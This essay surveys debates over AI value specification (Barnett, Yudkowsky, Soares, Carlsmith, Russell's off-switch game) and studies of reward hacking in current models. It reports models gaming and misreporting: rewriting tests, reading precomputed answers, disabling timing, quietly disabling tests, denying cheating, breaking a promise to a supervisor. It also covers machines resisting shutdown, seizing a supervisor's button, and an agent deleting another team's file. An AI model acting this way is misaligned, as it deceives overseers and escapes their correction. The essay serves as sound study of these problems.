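In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic because GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what its users intended. Barnett granted that MIRI had never said machines would fail to understand human values. But he thought its staff had expected trouble with the separate task of value specification, which means producing a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding alone doesn't provide such a function, because a machine that understands values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 does answer when asked, and Barnett expected its successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as people do, so that developers could use their answers as the function.

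Barnett's best evidence was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares retold the sorcerer's apprentice story from *Fantasia*, with Mickey Mouse and a cauldron, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares also distinguished between finding the right objective and making sure the machine actually pursues it, and said both needed critical work. Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

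Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In another exchange, he called it "incredibly unlikely" that he would have built an argument on machines misunderstanding people in 2007, 2017 or even 1997. He distinguishes a machine's predictions from its preferences. He argues that nobody knows how to reliably give a machine even a simple preference, and that human values are not simple. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if you could build the machine but don't address the main obstacle to building it.

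He makes the same distinction in his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that the complexity of human values bears on what a superintelligence would have to want. He is right about the pump, but the essay also covers intelligent genies, and it attributes the mother's death to what the user asked for. Readers could reasonably conclude that describing the wish was a large part of the problem.

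Bensinger asked how anyone would use GPT-4's judgment to make a superintelligence safe. He pointed out that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good would be just as short. Other participants thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the plan, while a language model built into the machine could follow the machine's reasoning at every step.

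Soares thought Barnett was looking at the wrong part of value specification. A model may correctly answer that you should call for help if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but this doesn't tell you which concepts a superintelligence could safely maximise. Soares didn't think people could name those concepts directly either, though he thought sufficiently careful people might do it indirectly, by pointing the machine at what humans would find worth pursuing after long reflection. If the machine used a language model's picture of human reflection instead, he expected small flaws to grow into large differences in where it ended up. He considered all this a smaller problem than getting a machine to aim at anything in particular.

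Barnett complained that his critics kept treating his claim about GPT-4's behaviour as a claim about its understanding. He said that GPT-4 carries out people's intentions and doesn't merely predict them. One critic replied that everybody had expected obedience from machines too weak to seize power. Barnett thought this would be a good answer only if the models were behaving well as part of a plan to take over later, and he saw no sign of that. But an AI that wants to make its sponsor happy needs no such plan. It can sincerely try to please the sponsor in the intended way until it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Barnett accepted that something similar was possible with GPT-4, but still thought its good behaviour should count as evidence.

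### Four claims in one

People who say that a model "knows human values" may be making any of four claims, and the two sides disagree about only some of them.

| Claim | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| The model can state human values | Yes, about as well as an ordinary person | Largely yes, and they always expected it of a superintelligence |
| Its judgment can serve as an objective | Nearly, and soon at an ordinary human level | Good answers to dilemmas don't settle what is safe to maximise |
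| Its judgment survives hard optimisation | Unproven for a superintelligence, though good supervision may be enough | No, and this is a large part of the difficulty |
| The model is moved by it | Its conduct is encouraging, but he doesn't claim that it cares | Nobody knows how to achieve this reliably in a powerful machine |

A model can judge plans well enough to be useful and still fail when a machine searches for the plans it scores highest. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a bad plan that the model scores above every good one. If you pick a plan at random, you have a 0.01% chance of getting one of these bad plans. If a machine picks the highest-scoring of 100 random plans, the chance is about 1%. If it picks from 100,000, the chance is more than 99.99%, although the model is as accurate as before. GPT-4's good answers are therefore much better evidence about a machine that considers a few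 ordinary plans than about one that searches as hard as the Outcome Pump.

A powerful machine might also interfere with the judge. In a later exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky pointed out that a value function has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If that thing is a person pressing a button, the machine may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful about supervision. He said that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and that supervisors can monitor the machine with tools that have no goals of their own.

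Several participants asked how Yudkowsky could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Nobody offered a test that both sides accepted. The only evidence left was the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which Barnett's side found more reassuring than MIRI's did.

Barnett seems right that MIRI presented writing the objective as a separate hard problem and that language models have made it easier, but his critics also seem right that it was never MIRI's main worry.

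### How exact the motives have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That November, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He reads the book as arguing that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training, and that a superintelligent AI could take over the world and rearrange it to suit those drives, leaving almost nothing that people would value.

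This is quite different from a wish that leaves out the son. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't much emphasize his old argument about leaving out a single value, because current technology is too crude: "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss." He thinks training may get part of the objective roughly right on the cases it covers, and the machine may then find that something its makers never intended scores highest.

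Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values would probably produce a worthless world if a machine optimised the whole future for them. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build that machine. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely and, above all, refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. Such an AI has to recognise a forbidden action and reject it. Carlsmith compares this to recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which a system can do reliably even if its concept of a cat differs a little from a person's. He suspects that a system would need a much more accurate concept to produce the most cat-like image possible.

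Carlsmith makes the same point with an invented motive called "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. A schmonest AI would be strange, but it would be dangerous only if the difference showed up where the AI could do serious harm and led it to do something worse than behave oddly. He thinks the book does too little to show that this would happen.

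He also answers the comparison with contraception. Natural selection couldn't have given early humans the aim of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are very early, so training is more likely to build its motives out of those concepts. He adds that if a model's bad behaviour in new situations is evidence that the problem is hard, its good behaviour there should count as evidence that the problem is easier.

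His proposal runs into problems when the instructions set a demanding long-term goal. Someone might tell an AI to make a lot of money over ten years without breaking the law. The more determined it is to make money, the more it has to gain from a harmful scheme that the rule doesn't quite cover, much as the Outcome Pump dropped the mother from a window once its user had ruled out explosions. An AI that gives the rule too little weight will break it when the stakes are high, but one that gives it unlimited weight may be so preoccupied with avoiding any chance of a violation that it is useless. Carlsmith regards these as real problems, but points out that an AI with entirely human ideas of law and honesty would have them too.

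Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it had more options. Carlsmith thinks this may happen but doesn't have to. Developers could make an AI more capable only in settings where it has no opportunity to seize power, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. One reader objected that an AI interested only in reward would also behave well as long as it couldn't escape its controls. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks developers should try extremely hard not to stake everything on AIs whose motives they don't understand.

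## Can a machine be built to do what is meant, and how well do current models manage it?

Programmers had a feature called "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) decades before anyone proposed it as a way to make AI safe. Warren Teitelman introduced DWIM in 1968, according to Xerox's 1983 *Interlisp Reference Manual*. He built it for Bolt, Beranek and Newman's version of the programming language Lisp, which later became Interlisp.

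DWIM ran when Lisp hit an error, such as an unrecognised function name. It fixed misspellings and some misplaced parentheses. *DWIM*, a chapter in a later Interlisp manual, describes these as mistakes that another Lisp programmer could correct without knowing what the program was for. Documentation from PARC, Xerox's research centre, gives the example of a user who types PRETTYPRNT. DWIM searches the functions that this user calls often, finds PRETTYPRINT, shows the user the correction and runs the function. DWIM also took into account what the user had been doing and which mistakes they had been making.

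Programmers tell a story about DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), which Teitelman added to the command interpreter at PARC. A colleague typed "delete \*$" to clear out old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so DWIM interpreted the command as "delete \*" and started deleting every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen. His command was correct as typed, and a program that followed it literally would have deleted nothing.

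DWIM had a CAUTIOUS mode, which asked for approval before making a correction, and a TRUSTING mode, which didn't. According to Xerox PARC's documentation, DWIM generally acted as if it were in TRUSTING mode when users typed something to be run at once, though it still asked for approval for a few kinds of correction. It always displayed a message about what it was doing, but in the story that message came too late to save the first files.

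Writers on AI alignment later used "do what I mean" for a machine that acts on people's intentions instead of their literal instructions. Rob Bensinger's objection, that programmers would still have to give the machine this aim, applies here too. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has proposed "do what I mean and check", in which the machine works out what a person probably wants and confirms it before important actions. This applies the idea behind CAUTIOUS mode to a much more powerful system. Asking for confirmation would have saved the files, but a machine also needs some reason to ask and to accept the answer.

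### King Midas and the missing variables

Stuart Russell tries to supply that reason in *Human Compatible* (2019). His preferred story is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food, drink and family. In Russell's modern version, people tell a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

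Russell argues that a system will often push a variable to an extreme if its objective leaves that variable out. Suppose a machine runs a bottling plant and its objective counts only bottles. It already makes a million a day, and it can take up to 100 units of water from a river, each of which yields one more bottle. It will take all 100, even though they add only 100 bottles to a million, because its objective gives no weight to the river.

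If extra water stopped helping after 40 units, taking more would not improve the machine's result. The argument therefore depends on a trade-off that continues to the extreme and a machine that optimises hard enough to exploit it. Such trade-offs are common, since most things people value require land, energy or time that a machine could use for something else.

Adding the river to the objective would fix only this case. Russell instead proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine would learn from a request for coffee that the person would like some, but would not conclude that coffee matters more than everything the person didn't mention.

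### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) why this kind of machine might let people switch it off. The machine wants whatever the human wants, but it doesn't know whether the human would like the action it is considering. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

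Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a human who knows which case it is, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone even without an order to do so.

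Humans make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when the human is wrong more than about 46% of the time. The human can therefore be wrong quite often before that happens, but less often as the machine becomes more confident.

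| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who is always right | Human error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain of what a human wants gains nothing by deferring to them, and it loses something if the human might be wrong. This is fine if its certainty is justified, but a machine that is wrongly certain has just as little reason to defer.

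Yudkowsky calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because the human's decision gives it information, so it should stop deferring once it has learned everything it can from people, even if it is still uncertain. Suppose it calculates that an action has a 0.7 chance of being good and that the human's judgment is no better than a coin toss. Acting is then more likely to be right than deferring, which has a 0.5 chance, and the machine will therefore act even if the human wants to switch it off.

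A defender of Russell can reply that a machine that has learned all this should know people's preferences very well, and that overruling a coin toss does little harm. This reply assumes that the machine was able to learn those preferences. If its designers left people's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers, more evidence will only make it settle on the least bad of the wrong answers. It will then stop deferring to people while they still have good reason to stop it. Designers also have to specify how behaviour relates to preferences, because a chess player who blunders doesn't want to lose. Russell's proposal doesn't eliminate the specification problem, but it does make it easier, because a broad range of possibilities is easier to write down than the right answer.

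### Instructions and training signals

Developers train today's language models with reinforcement learning rather than building them to play the off-switch game. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely in future. On programming tasks, the grader may just run some tests. By the time a user gives an instruction, the model already has whatever habits the scoring encouraged.

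A model that does the wrong thing may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have understood it and pursued some other measure of success. Both can look like specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing the intended task. A clearer request should fix a misunderstanding but may do little about a habit learned in training. Older game-playing programs, such as one that raced boats in *CoastRunners*, had too little information about their designers' intentions for anyone to draw this distinction.

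In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on software and AI research tasks. One task asked for a fast piece of code to run on a graphics chip. The model's program searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled the step needed to time the code properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

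On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its behavior was what the user wanted, so it may have misunderstood those. But misunderstanding can't easily explain the first case. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve a task as intended, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. The model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real-world research, though METR thought o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

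How often this happened depended heavily on the task. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in every run on one task from another set, where it could see the scoring code. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so it takes the cheating as evidence of something they learned in training.

Asking a model about its conduct doesn't always reveal what it did. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

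### Does a clearer instruction help?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without relying on a model's own account. It changes the tests in programming tasks so that no honest solution can pass, and any pass therefore means that the model cheated. In one task, the description implies that a function should return 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions forbid changing the tests, and the strictest version tells the model to stop and explain if a test contradicts the description.

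With the strict instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks adapted from real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that returned an object that compares as equal to anything, or code that counted how many times the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

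In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran a similar comparison for the security company Dreadnode, with 22 models and 23 hacking challenges. The models could cheat by looking up published solutions online or by reading the answer from the testing system. The strictest prompt included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

| Test | Model | Cheating with a looser instruction | Cheating with the strictest instruction |
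|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short programming problems (Zhong and colleagues) | o3 | more than 85% | 33% |
| Real software projects (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Real software projects (Zhong and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Hacking challenges (Kouremetis) | 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% |

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the cheating on the short problems. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests had arguably obeyed half of its instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't tell them to pass the tests. On the software projects, the strict wording made much less difference, and misreading probably doesn't explain why a model would cheat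 on half the tasks after such a clear warning.

The hacking challenges also show what can go wrong when someone patches a wish. Kouremetis found that cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system as the prompts became stricter. Four models cheated more after a warning than without one.

In some cases, letting models end a task by flagging it for a human reduced cheating more than a warning did. When Zhong and colleagues added this option to the contradictory software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option is a simple form of "do what I mean and check", and the results suggest that some models cheat partly because the task gives them no acceptable way to fail.

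### Whose approval the model seeks

When a model behaves better after a warning, it may have understood the user better, or it may have inferred that someone is checking for cheating. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change what the model believes about its grader without announcing the change in the prompt.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If a model follows its developers' wishes, the first copy should be more honest than the second.

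In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely than the early one. In one example that the researchers picked out, the model's reasoning noted that leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure and that the grader would run the tests. The model then broke its promise, choosing what it expected to score well over what its developers wanted.

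The researchers found the same trend in harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The later version sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law, while its choices among those three changed less. This makes it less likely that the later version had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue the score itself. It comes from a single training run on mostly short programming tasks, and the model had no safety training, so the rates don't directly apply to released models. Such a model differs from the literal-minded genie because it can ignore both the words of a request and the intention behind them if it predicts that the grader will reward something else.

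### How much current models cheat

By late 2026, some models rarely cheated in tests. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched that December, includes a reward-hacking test that reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

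The estimates are rough. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the top few models means little. But an error of that size can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Two Google models also differ by more than 50 percentage points, and it would be surprising if the worse one understood requests that much less well. The developers' training choices are a more likely explanation.

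Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tampering with scores. In an example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This closely resembles the genie story, because the agent did free up the space. The example alone doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the other team or knew about it and deleted the file anyway.

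A low rate of cheating in one setting may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Those agents might have taken the tests to be the real standard. But 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The agents that copied a rejected cheat can't have learned from the label that cheating was welcome.

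Researchers choose test tasks that tempt models to cheat, so models may cheat much less often in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

Users also complain about the opposite fault, agents doing more than they were asked. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may notice an unwanted change more easily than a faked test result. Still, many of these users seem to have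 encountered an overeager agent, like the programmer who wanted to delete his backups.
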